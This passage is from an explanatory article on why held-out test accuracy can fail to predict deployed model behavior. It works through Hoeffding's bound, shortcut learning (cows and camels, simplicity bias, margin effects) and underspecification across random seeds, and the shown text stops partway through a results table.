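# Shortcut learning and underspecification: why test accuracy can fail to predict how a model behaves in deployment

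## What a held-out test score measures

In supervised machine learning, developers collect inputs paired with correct answers, called labels, such as photographs of animals paired with the animals' names. A training algorithm then adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. A model that only memorized these examples would match every label but be useless on a new photograph, so developers test models on examples they kept out of training. The share of these that a model gets right is its held-out accuracy.

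A held-out test score has been the standard evidence that a model works since the late 1980s. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), that was when the US defense research agency DARPA, after years of disappointing AI projects, began to publish data for concrete tasks and to score models on data it had kept back. Most benchmarks still work this way.

A held-out test score can be misleading evidence of how a model will behave in deployment. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a property of the inputs that correlates with the right answer in the collected data but not in other data. Underspecification is a related condition in which one training procedure can produce many models that have equal held-out accuracy but behave differently on other data.

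### Training, validation and test sets

Developers usually shuffle their examples and split them into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's internal numbers, and the validation set to choose a design, choose settings and decide when to stop training. The model that scores best on the validation set tends to have been a little lucky on those particular examples, so its score tends to overstate how well it would do on others. Developers therefore need a separate test set, which they should use only once, at the end.

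A held-out test score estimates future performance only if the test examples and future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. A distribution is a fixed set of probabilities over pairs of input and label, such as how often cows appear in images, how often they stand on grass, and in what light. Draws are independent if the result of one doesn't affect the next. Statisticians call this the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed". Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and those from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD).

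Shuffling the data before splitting it makes the training and test sets alike, but it has no effect on the inputs the model will meet in deployment. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that shuffling also destroys useful information. The handwriting samples behind MNIST, a well-known set of digit images, came from different writers under different conditions, and MNIST's makers mixed them so that the training and test sets held similar writers. As a result, the split can't be used to test how a model copes with an unfamiliar group of writers.

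### Hoeffding's bound

Where the assumption holds, it buys a good deal. Take one finished model and let a be its true accuracy, the probability that it is right on a fresh draw. Each of n test examples contributes a 1 if the model is right and a 0 if it is wrong, and the measured accuracy â is the average of these. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the guarantee for test sets from it in a few lines. The chance of overshooting by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), the chance of undershooting is at most the same, and together:

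P(|â − a| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 test images, that is √(3.689 / 20,000), or 0.0136. So if a model gets 9,500 of the 10,000 right, we can say with 95% confidence that its true accuracy on that distribution is within about 1.4 points of 95%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The bound is cautious because it must also hold in the worst case, a model with accuracy near 50%. For a model at 95%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin nearer 0.4 points. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning works through this approximation in *Generalization in Classification*.

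According to *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), the bound holds for any model, training algorithm and training set, provided the test examples come from the distribution of interest. We can therefore certify a neural network's error rate without understanding why the network works. Guarantees derived in advance from the size of the training set are nearly useless for deep networks by comparison, because they might require trillions of examples, by the estimate in *Dive into Deep Learning*.

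But this generality limits what we can learn from the bound. The only information the proof uses about the model is a list of ones and zeros recording whether each answer was right, so the bound applies only to an average of ones and zeros. It is the same however the model arrived at its right answers.

### What the bound leaves out

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together are enough to infer a model's true accuracy from its test score. The test data must be independent of the model, they must be an i.i.d. sample, and there must be enough of them, which is the easiest condition to meet.

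The first fails when researchers keep going back to the same test set. For models fixed in advance, the damage is modest. With 10,000 test images, a margin of error that covers 10,000 such models at once is still only about 2.5 percentage points. The damage is worse when people design each new model after seeing how the last one scored, because the models then depend on the test set. Popular test sets are used for tens of thousands of evaluations, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), and the simple guarantee does not hold under this kind of reuse. Large language models can have a more direct version of the problem, since their training text may contain the test questions themselves. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares this to a student who received the exam paper beforehand. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. In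 July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a program that scores models on datasets their developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Keeping a test set secret doesn't help meet the second condition, because a hidden test set can be fresh and still be drawn from a different population than the one the model will meet in use. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the statistical work is in estimating the second from the first. The test data can't show how similar the questions in actual use will be to those in the benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the i.i.d. assumption "not directly testable".

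In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier to name the animals in pictures from ten fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Its error rate was 19% on pictures that the same cameras took on other days, and 41% on pictures from nine new cameras in the same region, with a similar mix of species. Each test set had more than 15,000 images, so sampling error cannot explain the 22-point gap. Both figures are sound estimates, but the first is for cameras the classifier was trained on, so someone planning to put up new cameras needs the second.

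### Cows and camels

The same paper by Beery and colleagues shows a commercial image-recognition service correctly labeling a cow in an alpine pasture but missing one on a beach. Arjovsky and colleagues turned this into a thought experiment about distinguishing cows from camels. Adding numbers to their example shows exactly where the guarantee from a held-out test score stops applying.

Suppose that half the photographs in a dataset show cows and half show camels, and that 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. One model labels any animal on grass a cow and any animal on sand a camel, so it is right 95% of the time. A second model responds only to the animal and is wrong on 5% of photographs, whatever the background. Both score 95% on a held-out test from this dataset. If fewer of the animals stood on their usual background, the first model's accuracy would fall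 and the second's would not.

| Test photographs | Animals on their usual background | Accuracy of the background model | Accuracy of the animal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Background independent of animal | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Pairing reversed | 5% | 5% | 95% |

The background model's accuracy equals the share of animals on their usual ground, so it falls to 50% in the second row and 5% in the third. Hoeffding's bound remains correct for both models. With 10,000 held-out photographs, it places each model's accuracy on the original distribution within 1.4 points of 95%, and a million photographs would only narrow both intervals around the same number.

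In this case, about 500 of the 10,000 held-out photographs reveal the difference between the two models. They show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, and the background model gets none of them right while the animal model gets about 475. Overall accuracy hides this difference because the background model makes up for it on the other 9,500. Anyone who thought to sort the photographs by background would find it immediately. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, the held-out set would have no such photographs on which to compare the models.

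### Features, shortcuts and shifts

The intended feature is the property of the input that the designers want the decision to depend on, here the animal. A spurious feature is a property that predicts the label in the training data but not in some setting where people will use the model. A shortcut, such as the background rule, is a decision rule based on spurious features. It passes the held-out test but fails when those features stop predicting the label.

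These definitions depend on where the model will be deployed. If every future photograph came from the same pastures and deserts, the background model would keep scoring 95%, and grass would be a useful feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) builds this dependence into a formal definition. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, and requires the spurious part to add information about the label, beyond what the core part supplies, in training but not in deployment. Taken literally, this means grass would not count as spurious if the animal's shape fully determined the label, because the background could then add nothing even in training. The definition suits cases where the intended feature does not fully determine the label, as when the animal is blurred or half hidden.

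Shortcuts have no agreed formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in use: a shortcut is a feature that works on i.i.d. data but fails under a distribution shift, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, or a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. These definitions often cover the same features, but they can disagree. For example, grass does not make an animal a cow, so it is a shortcut under the causal definition even if cows never leave the pasture. The first definition best suits a discussion of test scores because it is the one that concerns performance.

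A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or labels a model was trained and tested on and those it receives in use. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* sorts shifts by what stays fixed. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for any given input does not, as when a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs is given cartoons. In label shift, the classes become more or less common but each looks the same as before, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms don't change. In concept shift, the meanings of the labels change. The cows on the beach are a case of covariate shift, because the right label is still "cow" even though the background no longer predicts it. One rule is therefore right both before and after the shift, which isn't guaranteed in general. If the inputs stayed exactly the same and all the labels flipped, no learner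 could predict the change, so any guarantee about OOD performance requires an assumption about how the two distributions are related.

Sometimes using a model causes the shift. The same textbook gives the hypothetical example of a lender whose model learns that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender bases its decisions on this, all applicants start wearing Oxfords, and shoes no longer predict repayment.

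Not every drop in accuracy after deployment comes from a shortcut. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a randomized trial in which members of the public consulted language models about medical conditions. The models named the right condition 95% of the time when given complete case descriptions written by doctors, 83% when given queries in patients' own words, and 64% over a conversation of several turns. This 31-point drop reflects a change in what the models received. When real users had to reach the answer themselves with a model's help, they were right 34% of the time, and Raman and colleagues attribute this further 30-point drop to what people do with the advice. These results come from a single trial, and how the first 31 points divide depends on the order in which the conditions are relaxed.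 Still, a good part of the total drop comes from outside the model, and changing which features the model uses would not remove that part.

### Which rules survive which test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) arranges decision rules in four nested sets. The first and largest contains every possible rule, most of them worthless. The second contains the rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit, meaning they fail on held-out examples, and test sets exist to catch this failure. The third contains the rules that also pass the held-out test, and the fourth contains only those that generalize as the designers intended. Shortcuts pass the held-out test but fail on out-of-distribution data, so they are in the third set but not the fourth.

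In a toy experiment, they trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer followed the pattern. It had learned to classify the shapes by their position. At least three rules would have passed the held-out test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Three of the same researchers write in The Gradient's *Shortcuts* that position and shape were equally valid solutions under the training setup, so there was no reason to expect the network to learn shape rather than position.

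More held-out images would never have separated the three rules. An OOD test can, but only for the rules it targets. Varying the size of the objects makes the pixel-counting rule fail but not the position rule, so a developer who ran only that test might conclude that a network using position had learned shape.

Real models fit this scheme less neatly, because they can use both the animal and the grass and so lose only some of their accuracy on the beach. The innermost set has a deeper problem. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that for complex problems people mostly cannot write it down, which is why they turned to learning from examples. The data therefore cannot settle which rules are shortcuts, and a person has to decide which changes in the input should leave the answer the same.

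## How training comes to favor shortcuts

### Correlations in the collected data

People often photograph cows on the grass where they graze, so anyone who collects pictures of cows also collects pictures of grass. The background can therefore become correlated with the label even if nobody makes a mistake in collecting the data.

A much smaller regularity can have the same effect. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) altered CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, by changing one pixel in each training image so that all the images of a class had the same color at the same position. A ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, got 15.56% of unaltered test images right when trained on the altered images, compared with 94.01% when trained on the originals. Guessing would give 10%. The network trained on the originals still labeled 99.52% of the altered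 images correctly, so a good rule for the altered data existed, but training on that data did not produce it.

Using a spurious feature is sometimes statistically justified. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which measures how badly its outputs fit the labels. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right label. Suppose that what a model can detect of the animal in a photograph indicates the right label 95% of the time, that the background does too, and that their errors are independent. A model that uses only the animal can be 95% confident, which gives a loss of 0.199. A model that uses both can be 99.7% confident when they agree, but has to guess when they disagree. It is still right 95% of the time, but its loss is only 0.083. Ordinary training therefore favors using the background as well,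 even though this doesn't improve held-out accuracy.

This explanation fails when the intended feature completely determines the label. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of judging hair color from a photograph. The person's gender adds no information once the hair color is known, yet networks trained on celebrity photographs still use gender. The cause must then lie in the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

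### Simplicity bias

One such tendency is simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the number of cuts needed to separate the classes using that feature alone. One cut is enough if all positive examples lie above zero on some coordinate and all negative ones below, while classes that alternate in five bands take four cuts.

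One experiment used datasets in which every coordinate was enough to predict the label perfectly. One coordinate needed only a single cut to separate the labels, while each of the others had five bands. To find out which coordinates a trained network relied on, the researchers scrambled them by swapping in values from other examples. Scrambling all the five-band coordinates didn't change the network's predictions, but scrambling the simple one reduced its accuracy to chance. This held even with 249 five-band coordinates and one simple one. The networks could learn the five-band coordinates, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was removed.

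The bias can even lower held-out accuracy. In another dataset, the simple coordinate could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex coordinate, now with seven bands, could give 100%. The networks relied on the simple coordinate and scored about 95%.

Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, always pairing 0 with car and 1 with truck. Four standard image networks trained on these images used only the digit, and swapping the vehicles had no effect on their output. Yet one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

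Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result, but only for a network with one hidden layer and a dataset with one single-cut coordinate, one three-band coordinate and noise. Their experiments used real architectures on artificial data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers chose such datasets because "feature" has no general definition and natural images don't come divided into features. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tasks that depend on texture. Networks tended to learn from a few low-frequency components, which are the image's broad gradations of light and color, even though the many high-frequency components predicted the label better.

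The stacked-image result may also be less absolute than it first appeared. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) ranks the components that a network learns on the same task and finds that the top-ranked ones do respond to the vehicle half. Both findings can be true, since a network can represent a feature that doesn't affect its answer.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. It favors shortcuts partly because, with cross-entropy loss, examples that the model already gets right with confidence contribute almost nothing to the next step. Once the model can classify most examples this way using an easy feature, training does little to make it learn others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient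 Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it with a small network and two classes of points in a plane. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network stopped using the second dimension. Longer training, a different optimizer, and the usual regularizers (penalties and other methods for reducing overfitting) did not change this.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a two-layer network can favor a shortcut throughout training. The intended rule depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, which no single straight boundary can capture, while a third input usually equals the label. The network first learns to use the third input, exponentially fast, and this then suppresses the intended rule. Accuracy tends to 100% on examples that fit the shortcut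 and to 0% on those that contradict it, even with enough data for the network to learn the intended rule if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires the share of contradicting examples to shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows. When that share stays fixed, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the intended rule but also keeps the shortcut.

The amount of training data can also matter. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, in which a complex rule takes longer to describe but leaves fewer errors to record. The rule is described only once, while the number of errors it avoids grows with the dataset, so more data can move a learner from a simple shortcut to a complex intended feature. For the same reason, more data can also lead it to learn a complex feature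 that is unreliable. Experiments on a partly synthetic benchmark confirmed the predicted order in which features are learned.

### A worked example with margins

Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training and can't explain why a model favors one of two equally simple features. A small calculation shows what else can determine which feature it favors.

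Let the label y be +1 or −1. The intended feature equals y and the shortcut equals 3y, so a single cut is enough for either. A linear model multiplies the features by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and predicts the sign of the total:

score = w₁·y + w₂·3y = (w₁ + 3w₂)·y

The margin is the score times the label, here w₁ + 3w₂. It is positive when the model is right, and larger when the score is further from zero in the correct direction. Any weights with a positive margin classify every example correctly, so accuracy can't distinguish between them.

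Gradient descent still favors one solution over the others. The cross-entropy loss on an example with margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), which keeps falling as m grows and never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margin even after the model classifies every example correctly. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so if both weights start at zero, w₂ grows three times as fast as w₁ throughout training. Puli and colleagues build on a 2018 proof about linear models in general. It shows that when a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches, up to scale, the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

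In the example, we want the smallest w₁² + w₂² for which w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. The point on that line closest to the origin lies in the direction (1, 3), so the weights are (c, 3c) with c + 9c = 1. That gives (0.1, 0.3), whose squares sum to 0.1. The weights (1, 0), which use only the intended feature, also give a margin of 1, but their squares sum to 1, ten times as much.

Both models classify every held-out example correctly. If the shortcut disappears, so that the second feature is 0, the first model's score is 0.1y, which is still correct. If the shortcut reverses sign, its score is 0.1y − 0.9y = −0.8y, which is wrong every time. A model with weights (1, 0) would have passed the same held-out test and scored y in all three situations.

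The factor of 3 reflects only the shortcut's numerical size, since both features predict the label perfectly in training. For a shortcut equal to ky, the same calculation gives a score of (1 − k²)/(1 + k²) times y after a reversal. If the shortcut is half the size of the intended feature, the score is 0.6y and the model's predictions are still correct. The model gets every prediction wrong only when k is greater than 1.

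### Why a few counterexamples may not help

The example leaves out the counterexamples that most datasets contain, such as an occasional cow on sand. Add a single example in which the shortcut equals −3y. The weights must now satisfy both w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two gives w₁ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that qualify are (1, 0). Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, observed that with two clean features like these, the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut however rare the counterexamples are. Yet networks trained on data with 5% counterexamples often use the shortcut anyway. The paper attributes this to two causes, geometric skew and statistical skew.

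Geometric skew arises because real animals vary. The more examples a classifier has to fit using the intended feature, the larger the weights it needs to give all of them a margin of 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this growth on digit and photograph datasets and took it as a starting point without explaining it. It makes a mixed strategy cheap: use the background for the many ordinary photographs, and the animal only for the few exceptions. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed to fit everything, using only the intended feature in both cases. For a shortcut with values +1 and −1, they proved that its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies:

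1 − 2√r ≤ shortcut weight ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the shortcut weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then reduces the margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. If the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole dataset, r is 1 and the shortcut weight is zero.

Statistical skew comes from stopping training after a finite time. At the start, every example affects the weights about equally. If the shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of examples, the first steps increase its weight at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 of the rate they would with perfect agreement. Later steps should undo this, but their corrections are small because the loss is already small. Nagarajan and colleagues proved for linear models that the shortcut's relative influence can fade as slowly as 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, the influence that remains after 1,000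 steps is not halved until step 1,000,000.

To test statistical skew in neural networks, they made a balanced dataset in which each image appeared once with the spurious feature agreeing with the label and once with it disagreeing. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new points to fit, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the spurious feature. The theorems cover only linear classifiers. For geometric skew in networks, the evidence is a set of accuracy losses that the theory can explain. In one case, a ResNet's accuracy dropped by at least 10% after a colored line in the images lost its link to the class.

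A model can also fit the counterexamples to a shortcut by using accidental patterns in noise. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with one intended feature that predicted the label perfectly, a shortcut ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 features of pure noise. The model fitted all the training data, using the shortcut for the examples that matched it and the noise for the rest. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier does this when the shortcut is large enough, counterexamples are rare enough and there are enough noise features.

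If pursuing large margins causes the problem, limiting margins should reduce it. Puli and colleagues tried four loss functions that discourage margins above a certain size. On two image datasets and one dataset of online comments, accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup rose by about 5 to 10 points over ordinary training, averaged over two runs. This supports their explanation for real networks, although average accuracy on that subgroup did not exceed 82.8% on any of the datasets.

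Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that large margins are only part of the reason training favors shortcuts. They analyzed linear networks on clustered data, with most examples in clusters where the shortcut holds. They showed mathematically that the shortcut can dominate the trained model even when the loss controls the margin, because examples vary within each cluster and larger clusters have more weight in the fit. They also found related patterns in a ResNet-18.

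### How easily a network can extract a feature

The factor of 3 in the worked example is a simple case of what Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call availability, or how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. They contrast it with predictivity, or how reliably the feature indicates the label. To vary the two separately, they generated data from two hidden features, one that predicted the label 90% of the time and one that predicted it less often, and then amplified the less reliable one. With enough amplification, networks relied on that feature more than the best possible classifier would, and could even favor it over the more reliable one. This bias was stronger in deeper networks.

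Hermann and colleagues found the same thing with images. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify images of a circle and a square, where each shape's color indicated the class. The network favored the larger shape's color even when it was the less reliable guide. This may help explain why networks rely so heavily on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does. In photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, a ResNet-18 used the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background, cutting patches out of it or removing its color all improved accuracy on birds shown outside their usual habitat.

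Area is only one source of availability. In the one-pixel experiment, the pixel covered about a thousandth of the image, but it had exactly the same color in every image of its class. Li and colleagues point to variance instead. They found that networks learn high-variance features first, such as color in a set of digits where it matched the label 90% of the time and accounted for about a quarter of all variation in the data. Availability therefore has no single measure yet, and researchers risk calling a feature available simply because networks use it. The controlled experiments avoid this circularity by setting size or amplification beforehand.

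Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that availability biases networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear component, but not linear ones. The argument concerns very wide two-layer networks and uses several approximations. In the worked example, however, a linear model did give more weight to the larger feature. The results probably differ because the data differ. In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, the classes overlap, so no setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, and there is one best setting. A linear model can then cancel out a change in a feature's size by changing its weight. In the worked example, countless settings classify every example correctly, and the sizes of the features determine which one training reaches.

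### Excess parameters

A model is overparameterized when it has more capacity than it needs to fit every training example. Such models usually have better average accuracy, but Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that the extra capacity can reduce accuracy on groups that contradict a shortcut. They trained networks of increasing width to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs, where few of the blond people are men. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Wide networks that fitted the training data perfectly had worst-group error above 60%, although their average error was lower.

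Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models can memorize exceptions, and that training favors solutions that require less memorization. Suppose 300 of 3,000 training examples contradict a shortcut. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorize those 300. If the intended feature is misleading in 20% of cases, a model that uses it has to memorize 600, so training favors the shortcut. A small model can't memorize the 300 exceptions, so it has to find a rule that works for them too. Sagawa and colleagues proved this for a linear model with added noise features, under extreme conditions in which at most one example in 2,001 contradicts the shortcut. Worst-group error is at least two thirds when there are enough noise features for the model to memorize examples, and below one quarter when there are none.

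In simulations, the harm from larger model size disappeared when they removed the spurious feature or balanced the groups, as this explanation predicts. But they found this harm only when training gave extra weight to the rare groups. Under ordinary training, models of every size did badly on their worst group, because a small model can't fit every example and fitting the rare ones does little to lower its average loss. Excess capacity can make shortcut learning worse, but it isn't necessary for it. The linear model in Puli and colleagues' noise experiment also learned the shortcut, even though it had fewer parameters than training examples.

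### Correlation, use and failure

All of these accounts begin with a correlation in the training data and end with a model that fails. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Hongmin Li (2026) shows that one step in this sequence can happen without the next. Li's model has two inputs, an intended feature and a shortcut, each either +1 or −1. The correlation between an input and the label is the share of examples where they agree minus the share where they disagree, so a correlation of 0.8 means 90% agreement.

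First suppose that the intended feature is always right and the shortcut is right more than half the time, but not always. Li proved that logistic regression, a linear model trained on cross-entropy, gives the shortcut a positive weight when it includes a penalty on large weights, but that this weight is always smaller than the intended feature's. Because the two inputs are the same size, the shortcut can never outweigh the intended feature and change the model's answer. The model therefore makes no errors on any test data, even if the shortcut's correlation with the correct answer reverses.

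Li proved that when the intended feature is sometimes wrong, the model switches to following the shortcut on every example as soon as the shortcut's correlation with the label in training exceeds the intended feature's. Whether this does harm depends on the test data. In Li's simulations, the intended feature had a correlation of 0.55, which makes it right 77.5% of the time, and the shortcut had a correlation of 0.80 in training. The table shows the accuracy calculated from the formulas for Li's two test cases and one intermediate case.

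| Data | Shortcut's correlation with the label | Accuracy of the learned shortcut rule | Accuracy of the intended feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.80 | 90% | 77.5% |
| Test, slightly weaker | 0.70 | 85% | 77.5% |
| Test, much weaker | 0.20 | 60% | 77.5% |
| Test, reversed | −0.30 | 35% | 77.5% |

The learned rule is the same in every row. In the second row, it loses some accuracy but still does better than the intended feature. In the third, it does worse than the intended feature but better than guessing, and in the fourth, it does worse than guessing.

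These thresholds are exact only for Li's model, which assumes two binary inputs with independent errors, and the simulations check the formulas without testing real networks. Li's counterexamples still show that a model can put positive weight on a spurious feature without that feature ever deciding an answer, and that a model can follow a shortcut every time and still do well after a shift. To predict failure, a developer also needs to know how much the shortcut's correlation with the correct answer will weaken in deployment.

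## How models with equal scores come to differ

Training the same network twice on the same data can produce two models that have equal held-out accuracy but behave differently on other inputs, even though simplicity bias and the pursuit of large margins push every training run toward the same easy features. This can happen when the runs differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of examples.

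Let F be the set of all models that a given architecture can express, and let R(f) be the expected loss of model f on the training distribution, which a held-out test estimates. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, build their definition on the set of near-optimal models, F*. With R_min for the lowest loss available and ε for a difference too small to matter, we can write it as:

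F* = {f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. This matters only if they behave differently in deployment, because the developer then can't use held-out performance to choose among them, even when F* contains a model that would work well. Underspecification resembles a system with more unknowns than equations, where a solver returns one of many solutions. It can also arise with trained agents, when two of them earn equal reward in training but pursue different goals afterwards.

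### Structural failure and underspecified failure

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with an older explanation of why models fail in deployment, structural failure, in which the best-scoring model must use a spurious feature. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a model that ignores the ink will score lower on held-out photographs. But a model meant to help with the diagnosis will be given photographs of lesions that no one has marked yet.

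When a failure comes from underspecification, the intended feature alone is enough to predict the label. A model that relies on that feature scores as well as one that relies on a shortcut, but training may produce either one. D'Amour and colleagues argue that many perception tasks are like this, since the object in a photograph usually determines the label.

The distinction matters for the remedy, because removing the ink lowers held-out accuracy, while steering training toward a sound member of F* need not. Whether a failure is structural or underspecified can also depend on the metric. As in the earlier cross-entropy example, using the background as well as the animal can lower the loss without raising accuracy, so the failure is structural for a developer who compares losses and underspecified for one who compares accuracies.

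If a failure is structural, models trained in the same way should all share it, so variation between seeds is a sign of underspecification. A lack of variation doesn't rule underspecification out, though. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained consistently relied on the simple coordinate, even though other rules would have been just as accurate.

### The epidemic example

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard epidemic model that has only two parameters. In a population of N people, S are still susceptible, I are infected and the rest have recovered. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious:

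dS/dt = −β·S·I/N

dI/dt = β·S·I/N − I/D

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)·I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days and a rate of 0.25 with 20 infectious days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day (0.7 − 0.5 and 0.25 − 0.05).

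The peaks are very different. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating from the start of the epidemic gives I/N = 1 − S/N + ln(S/N)/(βD). Infections stop rising when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD), so the share of the population infected at the peak is:

peak = 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD)

| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth rate | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5% |
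| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.5% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.2 | 48% |

Holding out some of the early days as a test set would not distinguish these forecasts, and more accurate early counts would mostly make the estimate of 0.2 more precise. The curves diverge only as susceptible people run out. When one person in a thousand is infected, the growth rates in the second and fourth rows still differ by only about 1%.

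D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the epidemic model itself, so the equations were correct and only the parameters were unknown. They used gradient descent to fit the transmission rate, β, and the average infectious period, D, to the early infections. The result depended on the starting value of D, and two fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using other information, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

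A neural network can have far more parameters than training examples, which leaves much more room for models with equal scores to differ. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed a simple network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the second. Two independent draws of the first layer gave models with indistinguishable in-distribution error. But for either model, they could construct a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error and barely affected the other's. They designed the shift to increase one model's error, so the analysis proves only that such differences exist, and natural shifts may not expose them.

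### Fifty networks with different seeds

To look for the problem in real systems, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times, changing only a detail such as the seed. They confirmed that the models had nearly equal held-out performance, then ran stress tests, each designed to check one required behavior that the ordinary held-out test doesn't cover. They examined how much the stress test results varied, whether held-out performance predicted the variation, and whether the variation reflected systematic differences between the models.

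D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 models, a standard type of image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They also took BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million other images, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ImageNet 30 times. The BiT runs differed in their random seeds and in how the new weights were initialized. The stress tests used ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions at the highest of five strengths, and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in varied positions and settings.

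| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: mean accuracy | BiT: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
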